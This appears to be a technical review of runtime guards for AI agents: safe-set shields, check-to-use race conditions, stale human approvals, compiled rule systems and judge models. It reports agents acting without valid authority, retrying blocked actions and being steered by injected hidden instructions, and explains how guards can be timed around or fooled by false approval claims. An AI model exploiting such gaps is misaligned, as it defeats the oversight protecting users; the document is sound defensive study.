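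*ProbGuard* can also come with a statistical guarantee, for example that the computed probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. This would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household models. The driving models would need 185 to 1,016, but for a weaker guarantee that assumes unobserved transitions never happen. The experiments used 30 traces per household task or driving scenario, which is too few for the guarantee to apply to their results. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything about the past that matters. If they leave something out, more traces will not correct the error.

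The probability is an estimate of how likely this agent is to stay safe, given its past behaviour, whereas the safe set shows whether the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. If an agent often overspends, its estimated probability of staying safe could be low at a balance of 1,000, even though it could still avoid an overdraft. The estimate could also be high for an agent that has always behaved well, just before hidden instructions in an email change its behaviour. *ProbGuard* is therefore more useful as an early warning than as the only protection against an irreversible action.

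### When an agent forks, restores or merges its work

Some systems let an agent save a checkpoint, fork its work into several branches, restore an earlier checkpoint, or merge branches. These operations change what the agent can do next, but they don't undo actions outside the system. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a safe set to these operations.

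In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored files don't show the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay both suppliers. To prevent this, the system keeps a record that the agent cannot change. The record shows which calls refer to the same action, so if the agent asks for approval again after restoring the checkpoint, the system reuses the existing approval.

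Before a fork, restore or merge takes effect, a checker lists every complete order of calls that would finish the task within the policy. It then removes any order whose beginning would leave a required result with no permitted way to finish, and checks the rest again. The system allows exactly the orders that remain, which are the largest safe set of executions.

This procedure can reject a combination of two plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a company requires its agent to keep both a normal and an emergency release possible. The normal plan is to get approval and then deploy, and the emergency plan is to deploy and then file a report. The policy forbids getting approval after deploying.

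1. The checker starts with two permitted orders: "approve, deploy" and "deploy, report".
2. If the agent deploys first, the normal release can finish only with a late approval, which the policy forbids. The checker removes "deploy, report".
3. The emergency release now has no permitted order left, even at the start. The checker removes "approve, deploy" as well.

Nothing remains, so the checker rejects the combination and returns the list of removals as proof. It could have accepted the workflow without the emergency plan, but the company requires that plan and the agent has no authority to drop it. The company could authorise that change itself.

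Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts an operation exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. They verified the core of the proof in the proof language Lean and proved the more general parts by hand. The result assumes that every tool call goes through the trusted system, that the system's record is correct, and that the system has a complete, finite list of the relevant calls before it checks the operation.

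The checker took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to accept operations with 2 to 128 possible results. The number of orders in which calls can happen is a more serious limit. Six calls that can happen in any order have 720 possible orders, the most in the timing tests, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The tests cover the checker's decisions and speed, not how often real agents would request an unsafe operation.

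### Weighing a short look-ahead against a long one

A longer look-ahead can catch dead ends that a shorter one misses, but it needs more computation. For the safe set, most of the computation happens in advance. Gu and Zhu's procedure takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of possible actions and events. The number of states can grow very large (state explosion). *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives a formula for one kind of shield, in which a rule with 3 states produces a game with at most 114 states and a rule with 20 states produces one with at most 84 million.

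Checking only a limited number of steps ahead requires less computation. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields for 31 Atari games that looked a fixed number of steps ahead and still produced the safest agents available for those games at the time. Another method computes the next *n* steps while the agent is running, so it doesn't have to store the whole safe set. It can't guarantee an answer by a given time, which makes it unsuitable for a car in traffic, but a payment to a supplier can usually wait a few seconds. With any fixed limit, as in bounded model checking, a violation may occur one step beyond the last one checked.

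Model errors also matter more the further ahead the check looks. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Hand-written models can be wrong just as easily. If the company keeps 600 in the account and payroll turns out to be 650, the balance falls to −50. If the model overestimates payroll at 900, the check allows only 100 in payments and refuses 300 that the company could have afforded.

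Caution about the environment also causes false blocks. Suppose a customer is due to pay the company 300 before payroll. If the customer pays on time, the agent can pay 500 and the account will still hold 200 after payroll. But the customer might pay late, so a check based on the safe set refuses the 500 payment. If the model of the environment allowed anyone to debit any amount at any time, no balance would be safe.

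Looking further ahead can reduce refusals. Gu and Zhu give an example in which an agent can finish a task directly or take a detour through a state where it keeps proposing a forbidden action. The maximally permissive supervisor allows the detour, because the state is safe, and then refuses the forbidden action each time. If the agent proposes the detour half the time at the start, and the forbidden action 99% of the time once on the detour, the task takes 51 model calls on average. With a stricter supervisor that refuses the detour, it takes an average of 2.

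The stricter supervisor is better only if the estimates of the agent's behaviour are accurate. If an agent chooses the detour 99% of the time but then proposes the forbidden action only 1% of the time, the stricter supervisor needs 100 calls and the permissive one needs 2. Both prevent violations, so a wrong estimate only wastes time. The calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, although a language model may well change its proposal in response to the error message.

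A long look-ahead is therefore most useful when a few predictable events, such as a payroll debit or a release freeze, can break a rule. A company can sometimes avoid needing one by changing the system. If it moves the 600 for payroll to an account the agent can't use, a one-step check on the remaining 400 gives the same protection.

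## What happens if the state changes between the check and the effect?

A check can read the state correctly and still allow a bad action, because the state may change before the action takes effect. Suppose the purchasing agent's account holds 1,000 and the agent proposes to pay 800. The check reads the balance and approves the payment. Before the bank processes it, another party debits 300. The payment then takes the balance from 700 to −100, which breaks rule A.

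Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, and the classic case comes from Unix. Some Unix programs have more privileges than the person who starts them. Such a program might call `access` to find out whether that person may use a file, then call `open` to open it. Both calls refer to the file by name, and between them an attacker can make the name point to a different file. Dean and Hu, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004), proved that no portable, deterministic fix exists unless the system calls change, and proposed a probabilistic defence instead. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke this defence and a stronger version of it, and concluded that privileged programs must never use `access`.

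For files, a program can avoid this problem by opening the file once and running every later check on the open file, which no longer depends on the name, or by using a single system call that both checks and acts.

### How long the gap is for agents

The gap between check and effect is usually longer for an agent than for an ordinary program because the language model needs time to choose the next action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in tool-using agents. It hand-labelled 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. The labels identify tasks where a change could do harm but don't measure how often it does. In the Slack tasks, merging two such calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Combining this with a rewritten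 prompt and an automatic detector reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on web pages that changed while the agent was planning. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten agents failed. Three did avoid clicking on advertisements and pop-ups that had moved into the target's place, because they selected page elements by identity instead of screen position. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only these two studies on the subject.

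### The atomic decision boundary argument

In April 2026, Fernandez argued in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that improving a check cannot close the gap while the check and the action are separate steps. The argument uses the transition system from the purchasing example and two functions. D(*s*, *a*) returns the verdict on action *a* in state *s*, and T(*s*, *a*) returns the state that the action produces. A *split* system applies D and T in separate steps, so the environment can change the state between them. An *atomic* system applies both in one indivisible step.

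The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The check allows some admissible action, and some action of the environment can make an action inadmissible.
- The check cannot prevent, delay or reorder the environment's actions.
- In a split system, the environment may act at any point between the decision and the execution.
- The check can read the present state but cannot foresee later ones.

The proof constructs a trace in which a split system fails. With the payment of 800, it looks like this:

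| Step | Balance afterwards | Is a payment of 800 admissible now? |
|---|---:|---|
| the check decides "allow" | 1,000 | yes |
| another party debits 300 | 700 | no |
| the system carries out the recorded decision | −100 | no |

An atomic system cannot produce this trace. If the payment comes first, the account holds 1,000 and the payment is admissible. If the debit comes first, the account holds 700 and the system refuses the payment.

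Escalating a suspended action to a person has the same weakness. The person's approval is a new decision about the state at that moment. If the system then carries out the action as a separate step, the state can change again before the effect. Fernandez proves that escalation keeps the guarantee only if the final test and the effect form one step.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. One is that a harmful change can occur, another is that it can fall in the gap, and the proof puts the two in order. Read literally, the first assumption is too weak, because it doesn't require the harmful change to affect the same action that the check allowed. A system with one action that is always permitted and another that is always forbidden would satisfy it and never fail. For the proof to work, the check and the harmful change must concern the same state and action, as they do for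 the payment. Locks and transactions aren't counterexamples, since Fernandez counts any mechanism that closes the gap as an atomic boundary.

The argument is most useful for testing whether anyone can change a fact that a design's rule depends on after the system last reads it. By this test, the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar are both split designs, because they return a verdict and leave another program to act on it. Adding a live data source or repeating the check shortens the gap between check and effect but doesn't remove it. Dean and Hu had already proved a similar impossibility result for one pair of system calls. Fernandez extends the analysis from a single file to all the facts that a rule depends on, and adds escalation.

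The theorem doesn't apply if nothing else can act during the gap, or if nothing in the environment can make the action inadmissible. Rule B illustrates the second case. The flag is raised only when the agent reads a confidential file, so if the agent makes one call at a time, a message that the check has allowed remains admissible. If changes arrive at random instead of at the worst moment, Fernandez accepts that a split system still gives a probabilistic assurance, so shortening the gap is still useful.

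An atomic check does not guarantee rule A either. A debit after the payment can still overdraw the account unless the check accounts for later debits and keeps a reserve.

### Remedies and what each needs from the tool

| Remedy | Applied to the payment | What the tool must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | the bank tests the balance and pays in one indivisible operation | the facts and the effect in the same database |
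| Lock | nobody else can debit the account until the payment is complete | a lock that every other party has to respect |
| Version number | the bank pays only if the account's version is the one the check read | a version that changes with every relevant fact |
| Condition in the request | the bank pays only if the balance is at least 800 | requests that can carry a condition |
| Reservation of funds | the bank sets 800 aside when the check runs and pays from that | holds that bind other parties and expire if unused |
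| One-use permission | the bank accepts a token for this exact payment, once | a service that uses up the token in the same step as the effect |
| Second check | the check reads the balance again just before sending the payment | a balance that the check can read |

Reserving 800 leaves 200 for everyone else, so the bank would refuse the other party's debit of 300. This protects rule A but may cause a different problem if that debit was the payroll.

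*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies on a PostgreSQL database. The tests used sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and a second program changed the data between the check and the write. Each method was tested on 3,520 scripted attempts. An attempt counted as safely completed if the final state was right, even if the second program had produced it.

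| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless cases blocked | Safely completed | Median time (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | 45.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.22 |
| Second check, then write | 45.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.30 |
| Version number | 0.0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 |
| Condition in the write | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 0.19 |
| Transaction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 0.68 |
| Lock | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 0.52 |

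The lock completed the most attempts because it made the second program wait. But a system can't reasonably hold a lock for the hours a person might take to approve an action.

The second check did not help here because the change always came just after it. When up to sixteen programs changed the data at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a second check ended in an unsafe write, compared with 66.0% in one of the busiest settings with no check at all. A second check therefore protects well against accidental changes but poorly against someone who can time a change to come just after it.

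Jiang and colleagues likewise added a check just before each browser action. The check cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and prevented every failure in their 14 test cases. But it cancels the action after almost any change to the page's content or layout, so a refreshed advertisement can stop a harmless click.

Version numbers have the same drawback, since they show that something changed but not whether the change matters. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already issued the refund. The paper's program, ATR, records the conditions that justify an action and retests only those that a change could affect.

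A condition protects only the facts it mentions. Zheng, Long and colleagues tried five dangerous changes that their conditions didn't cover, and the guard let all five through every time. In one, a job began using a file just before the agent deleted it, and the database recorded that use in a different table. They then made the delete command search for such references. The search caught references already saved but missed all 100 that another transaction was still saving. The deletion was safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

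The version number must also come from the program that read the data, because a language model may copy it wrongly. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the database accepted a write it should have refused. This made 14.7% of that model's attempts unsafe.

After a refusal, the agent may try again. In the same study, four small models received different explanations for why an action was blocked, in cases where no retry could be safe. They retried in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, but in 1.6% when given the true state and the exact condition that had failed.

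### When another service holds the facts

A transaction at the bank can't cover an approval stored somewhere else. In a scripted test by Lyu and colleagues, the refund limit fell after the last check, but the shop's database compared only the order's version, so it issued the refund in all 100 repetitions. When the database also had to compare the refund policy's version, it rejected all 100, because it could check both versions in one step.

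One-use permissions are for cases where checking the approval and making the change can't happen in a single step. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), the approval service first confirms that the approval is still valid, then issues a permission that names the exact change, the version of the thing to be changed, an expiry time and a single-use number. The service that makes the change checks all of these and uses up the permission in the same step as the write. If a reply gets lost and the agent resends the request, the second attempt fails.

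If the approver withdraws consent after the approval service has issued a permission, the permission remains usable until it expires. A short lifetime limits this risk but can also stop legitimate work. When sixteen workers shared one client process, almost no requests finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own process, more than 95% finished in time, as long as the workers were changing different things. When all sixteen tried to change the same thing, only one could succeed, because its write advanced the version and the other permissions specified the old one.

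Fernandez proposes a similar token, which a system issues and consumes in the same ledger operation. This protects the facts recorded in the ledger. If the balance is at a bank that doesn't verify the token, it can still change between the check and the effect.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* explains what a second check can establish without such help. Suppose an agent checks a draft passport application and records that it passed, and the applicant then edits a required field. The recorded result is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the old draft. Before acting, the system must therefore test the current evidence, its authority and the change it proposes to make. The paper proves that a sound guard may accept an observation only if the action would be acceptable in every possible world that fits the observation. If the guard read a balance of 1,000 one second ago, somebody may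 have debited 300 since then. Unless the bank rules out such a debit, a sound guard must refuse the payment of 800.

### Why a person's approval goes stale

A person may take minutes or days to answer an approval request, so the state has more time to change than it does between two automatic steps. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes a $42,000 payment that passes every control and that the company correctly approves. Three minutes later the company places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment goes out.

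Agent software often fails to detect such changes. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, shows the reviewer the state at the time of the request and later runs the approved call without checking the state again. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the data in between. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that were no longer authorized, while an added check blocked all 28 in matching runs. The problem can also occur without any outside change. Five models each put two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, and LangChain still applied the second.

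Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products, all for faults the vendors had fixed. In five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change. For example, a user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the agent would run it even after someone had rewritten the script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. A remedy therefore has to compare the approval with both the exact action and the current state.

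The system also has to check that the same approval is both valid and for the current version. Suppose a ticket is now at version 8. Approval 3, for version 7, is still valid, but the owner has withdrawn approval 4, for version 8. If the system checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass even though no valid approval covers version 8.

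*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) deals with stale approvals through a *runtime assurance contract*, a set of conditions that must all hold before an agent may act. An unknown result counts as a failure. The contract ties each approval to the versions of the context, rules, software component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If any of these changes before the action, the approval is void. Even if nothing has changed, the system tests all the conditions again before acting. The reviewer going off duty does not by itself void an approval.

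In 18 short scenarios that Zabolotnii wrote by hand, the full contract gave the intended result every time. A version that kept earlier checks and approvals valid after changes did so in 13. In a later test with 24 new scenarios, the contract did no better than a separately written program with the same features, so the benefit seems to come from tracking versions and approvals, however a developer organises the rules. The state can still change after the contract's final check unless the tool runs that check and the effect as a single step.

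Tying an approval to too many facts creates needless work. Santos-Grueiro's check tied approvals to the whole version of a ticket, so it refused writes after someone changed a field the agent never read. Muro suggests deciding in advance which conditions must stay true until a payment goes out. A fraud review of the supplier should affect whether the approval still holds, but a change to the supplier's logo shouldn't. The company also has to decide what happens if the fraud service doesn't respond.

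Telling the agent about a change helps, but it can't replace the check, because an owner can still withdraw an approval after the agent has read its last message. In 36 runs per model in which an approval or a related fact changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority 25 times when it wasn't told of the change and once when it was. With notice, the count fell from 30 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 34 to 10 for Gemma 4 31B.

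### Outside services that offer no transaction

Many outside services, such as mail servers, accept no conditions, locks or tokens. For these services, the system that runs the agent can hold the effect back until the whole task has passed its checks (staging), release it after a set delay, or let it happen and compensate for it later.

| Method | When the effect occurs | If the state changes first | Main drawback |
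|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | when the whole task has passed its checks | the system drops the effect | later steps can't use its result |
| Delay | after a waiting period | someone can cancel it | someone has to notice in time |
| Compensation | immediately | a further action makes amends | some effects have no remedy |

*Atomix* (2026) shows why one method is rarely enough. In its example, an agent books a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email that cannot be unsent. The paper's runtime system therefore separates running a tool from making its effect final. *Cordon* (2026) stages all outside effects until the whole task passes validation. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) also treats the task as one unit, and rolls back or compensates for its effects if the task doesn't meet its conditions.

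Staging suits the email because nothing else in the task depends on it, but a refundable hold is better for the flight if the agent needs the booking reference to choose a hotel. Delay is easiest to add where the effect is destructive and rarely urgent. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before destroying a deleted volume.

Staging and delay prevent some losses, but they also lengthen the gap between the check and the effect. An email that waits until the end of a long task may depend on an approval that is hours old, so the system has to check again when it releases the email. Santos-Grueiro tested this by adding an approval check to Atomix. Without the check, Atomix released all ten staged publications, although six had no valid approval by then. With the check built into the final write, Atomix released only the four authorised publications. Two of the six it blocked had passed an earlier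 check and lost their approval just before release.

The database that received that final write could test the approval and publish in one step. A mail server can't do this, so there is always a short gap between the check and sending the email.

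## Should fixed rules, a judge model or a person decide?

Suppose the purchasing agent has read a confidential contract and now wants to email the supplier that a delivery will be late. Rule B blocks the email until a person approves it, even though the email reveals nothing from the contract. A language model acting as a judge could read the email and allow it. A person might also know that the supplier signed the contract and has its own copy. But the judge may miss a leak in another message, and the person may not answer until tomorrow.

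| Decider | What it can apply | Typical errors | Time per decision | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | limits, lists, the order of events, recorded approvals | missing cases nobody foresaw, blocking harmless exceptions | microseconds to milliseconds | rules and the code behind them |
| Judge model | rules that depend on meaning, such as "matches the user's request" | misreading text, answering the same question differently | often seconds | plain-language rules, new tests when the model changes |
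| Person | anything the person knows or can find out | approving without reading, answering too late | seconds to days | someone has to be available |

### Trigger, check and response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing fixed rules. Each rule has a *trigger* (the event that activates it), a *check* (conditions that must all hold for the response to apply) and an *enforcement* (the response). In the paper's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. When the user writes "transfer $100 to Bob", the agent sends the money without asking if Bob is the user's son, but asks first if Bob is a new colleague.

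In this form, rule B becomes:

```
rule @confidential_send
trigger send_message
check confidential_read_since_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The language has no temporal operators, so the condition in the third line stands for ordinary code that a developer has to write to track rule B's flag.

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, have a language model re-examine the plan, or run an action of its own. Running its own action could even let it enforce rule C. Each clock tick would trigger a check for a payment of age 3 without a receipt, and if there was one, the rule would file the receipt.

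Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. It stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots in ten categories of danger, and all traffic violations in a set of self-driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. Because the researchers wrote rules for these same domains, the results show that the AgentSpec language can express such rules, but they are little evidence of how it handles dangers that a rule's author doesn't foresee.

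They also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write the rules. For the household robots, 95.6% of the cases its rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the unsafe cases. Its rules also identified 87.3% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

### Compiling a written policy

Most companies already have their rules in prose, and translating them into fixed rules by hand takes an engineer's time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that does most of the translation. The resulting rules decide on each call without using a model.

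A NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it applies to, and the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, so the compiler writes confirmation and permission requirements as preconditions where it can.

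The compiler works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a prepared list and to the tools it should guard. NOMOS repeats this step five times because the answers vary.
3. Ordinary code tests whether each candidate rule could work at all, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't. It then drops any rule that only a minority of the five runs produced.
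4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids using the flight-change tool on those bookings. The third step confirms that the tool exists and takes a reservation number, which the code needs to look up the cabin class.

Without the third step, many of the rules would be useless or harmful. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. NOMOS detected the deadlock by comparing the blocked tools with a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and removed the two authentication tools from the rule. In the airline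 policy, a rule requiring customer confirmation also covered eight tools that only look up or calculate something, so a customer would have had to approve a flight-status check.

| | Airline policy | Retail policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Faulty candidates repaired or rejected | 29 | 7 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the other candidates were duplicates. In a separate test with all the safeguards switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could never work. A more powerful commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so the tests are still needed even with a better translator.

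At run time, the rules use only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's statement that the customer has agreed does not count as evidence. Yu and colleagues tested the rules on customer-service conversations from τ²-bench and counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| | Changes made by the agent | Changes that broke the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
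| Airline, no check | 353 | 66.3% |
| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no check | 611 | 30.8% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 6.9% |

The agent, a small open-weight model, made far fewer airline changes with NOMOS because the rules blocked 226 attempts. The size of the improvement depends on how the policy is interpreted. These figures are based on requiring a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has announced, the rates without a check are only 36.8% and 13.6%, and NOMOS reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

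In AgentDojo's banking tasks, 46.5% of attacks succeeded without a check and none did with NOMOS. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment that the attacker had prompted, but the policy allowed it because the recipient was already in the account's payment history.

### Errors that compilation leaves

A rule can pass every structural test and still differ from the policy in meaning. The airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the compiled rule blocked every use of the flight-change tool, so it refused legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake.

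Other rules were too weak. In one travel task, hidden text told the agent to create a calendar entry for a hotel booking. The policy allows only events the user asked for, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for any change. This user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule allowed the calendar entry.

The compiler can also miss a clause entirely, and then nothing at run time shows that the rule is missing. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 were of two clauses that NOMOS had no rule for. Another 14 were of the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiled rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address.

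NOMOS checks for rules that block too much by replaying them over old conversations in which an unprotected agent succeeded. It flags a rule that would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. The replay caught this because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests. The replay can't find weak or missing rules, because they refuse too little. The structural tests also miss cases where two rules each block the tool the other one needs.

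The main argument for fixed rules is that people can inspect them and that the same facts always produce the same verdict. Yu and colleagues' compiled rules also did about as well as their hand-written ones. But a person still has to prepare the compiler's list of possible conditions, which had 34 entries for the three τ²-bench policies, and write the code that evaluates each one. A clause that needs a condition outside the list has no rule until someone adds that condition.

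### Deriving the rules from the user's request

A company policy can't include the details of each user's request. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a new specification from each request. For example, if a user writes, "Update the schema. Do not delete data without my permission," a language model turns this into a single goal with parameters and constraints, written in Prolog, a logic language. It then breaks the goal into steps, each with a condition that must hold beforehand and a result that should hold afterwards. It also lists risky patterns, such as `DROP`, the database command that deletes a whole table.

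If the agent proposes to drop a database table, the check finds the pattern, blocks the command and suggests altering the table or asking the user. The check also keeps a list of the results of approved steps. If a step needs a result that isn't on the list, the check blocks it and names the step that has to come first.

On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, RefineAct reduced the share of runs with a failure from 77% to 39%. The agent corrected itself after 68% of the blocked actions. The translation is an obvious weak point, because a Prolog interpreter rejects a specification with faulty syntax but can't detect one that misses what the user meant. For example, a blocklist that contains `DROP` but not `DELETE` would still let the agent empty every table.

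The request may also lack a fact that the rule needs. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system in which a model writes permissions for each request, on the same banking tasks. Of 288 attacks, 16 succeeded, 12 of them during two tasks in which the user asked to pay a bill. Neither request named the account to pay, so permissions based on the request couldn't exclude the attacker's account. NOMOS could exclude it because its policy permits only payees that the user has named or that appear in the payment history. But in one of the two tasks, the correct account number appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS also refused the legitimate payment.

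### Google's judge model

Google's semantic governance policies are rules written in plain English that a language model applies to every proposed tool call. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that the feature was in preview (*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts any response in which the agent's model proposes a call, before the agent receives it. The gateway passes the call to the judge model along with the user's request, the conversation, the available tools and the company's rules. The call must obey the rules and match what the user asked for. If it fails either test, a denial message replaces it, so the agent has no call to run.

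In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the judge rejects a refund of $89. In another, the user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email. No rule forbids the email, but the judge rejects it because it doesn't match the request. Comparing the action with the request addresses the weakness behind the hotel entry in the NOMOS experiment, where the fixed rule could determine only that the user had asked for some change.

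The case for a judge model is strongest when a rule depends on what a text means. Pogorelec describes a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. Code can easily check the addresses, but deciding whether an attached draft reveals the results requires reading it. A compliance team can also change such a rule by editing a sentence.

Rules for a judge model need precise wording. Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends exact limits and terms that match the tool's arguments, such as a maximum of 72 for `duration_hours`, because a judge model handles words like "reasonable" poorly. Ordinary code could apply many of these rules at least as reliably.

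The judge also relies on claims made in the conversation. In another example from the same guide, a marketing campaign needs a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice-president has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge accepts this as documentation. Any user could start the campaign by making the same claim, even if it were false. A fixed rule that looks up the approval in a record the user can't edit would be much safer.

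Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode in which the judge logs its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. A company can start in this mode to look for mistakes before they stop any work.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on how judge models err. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, assess 159 customer-service calls against the clauses in their hand-written rules, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. The judge was wrong in 30 of these cases, according to the records. For example, it treated some future flights as already flown, and it rejected cancellations made 23 hours after booking although the limit was 24 hours. The rules were wrong in 3 cases. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation clause, and one stayed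 unresolved. The researchers deliberately included many violations in the sample, so these numbers aren't overall error rates, and newer models may do better.

A judge model is also slower. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to check each change instead, the average airline conversation took 37.1 seconds, up from 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. This works out to about 11 extra seconds per decision, though some of the difference may come from the conversations themselves. Each check also costs money, and a sample log entry in Google's guide shows 1,859 tokens for one refund. If an agent already takes seconds to choose an action, the delay may be tolerable before a payment but a nuisance before every file read.

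### Adding a probability threshold

*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the work between code and a judge model. Its program, JevAct, compiles a policy in advance into a Python function, a list of yes-or-no questions, and a formula that combines the answers. Before the agent makes a change, the function checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. The judge, Kev-27B, answers only questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. It outputs a probability for each possible answer rather than text, and all the questions about a tool call share one pass through the model.

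JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%. It sends the call back to the agent if the function finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the formula. Suppose rule B produced the question "Has a person approved this email?" and the judge gave "yes" a probability of 10%. JevAct would count this as a "yes" and allow the email to be sent, even though probably no one had approved it.

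Whether that is sensible depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a call breaks the rule, *L* the loss if it goes ahead and does, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate call. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Blocking only when *p* reaches 95% makes sense if a false block does 19 times as much damage as a violation (*C* = 19*L*). For an irreversible payment, a violation would normally do more damage than a false block, so the threshold should be far lower. The formula is also reliable only if the judge's probabilities are accurate, which *Think Before You Act* warns is not guaranteed.

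The developers further reduced false alarms by dropping questions that the judge often answered with a confident "violation" during development. This removed 17 of the 86 questions for the airline policy. The dropped questions may have been badly worded, but removing them could also leave a real requirement unchecked.

JevAct was built mainly to help agents finish tasks correctly. The share of telecom tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. Those tests also included a check for giving up too early, which may explain much of the gain. On airline tasks, which used only the check on changes, the share rose for four models and fell for two. For some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the check rarely intervened on airline tasks, sending back only 0.08 proposals per run in that model's case.

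### When a person decides

A person can get information that isn't in any record, for example by phoning a supplier to confirm a new account number. They can also take responsibility for an exception, which neither a rule nor a judge model can do. But every request for approval interrupts someone, and an agent can produce a lot of them.

In the NOMOS tests, missing confirmation caused 61% of the refusals in the airline conversations and 84% in the retail ones. After each of these refusals, the agent had to ask the customer for confirmation before continuing. NOMOS uses up a confirmation with every attempted change, even if the attempt fails. In one conversation, the customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the rules blocked the agent's second attempt. The agent told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and handed the conversation to a human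 instead of asking for a new confirmation. Using up confirmations prevents an agent from departing from what the customer agreed to, but it can also delay a change that the customer has just approved.

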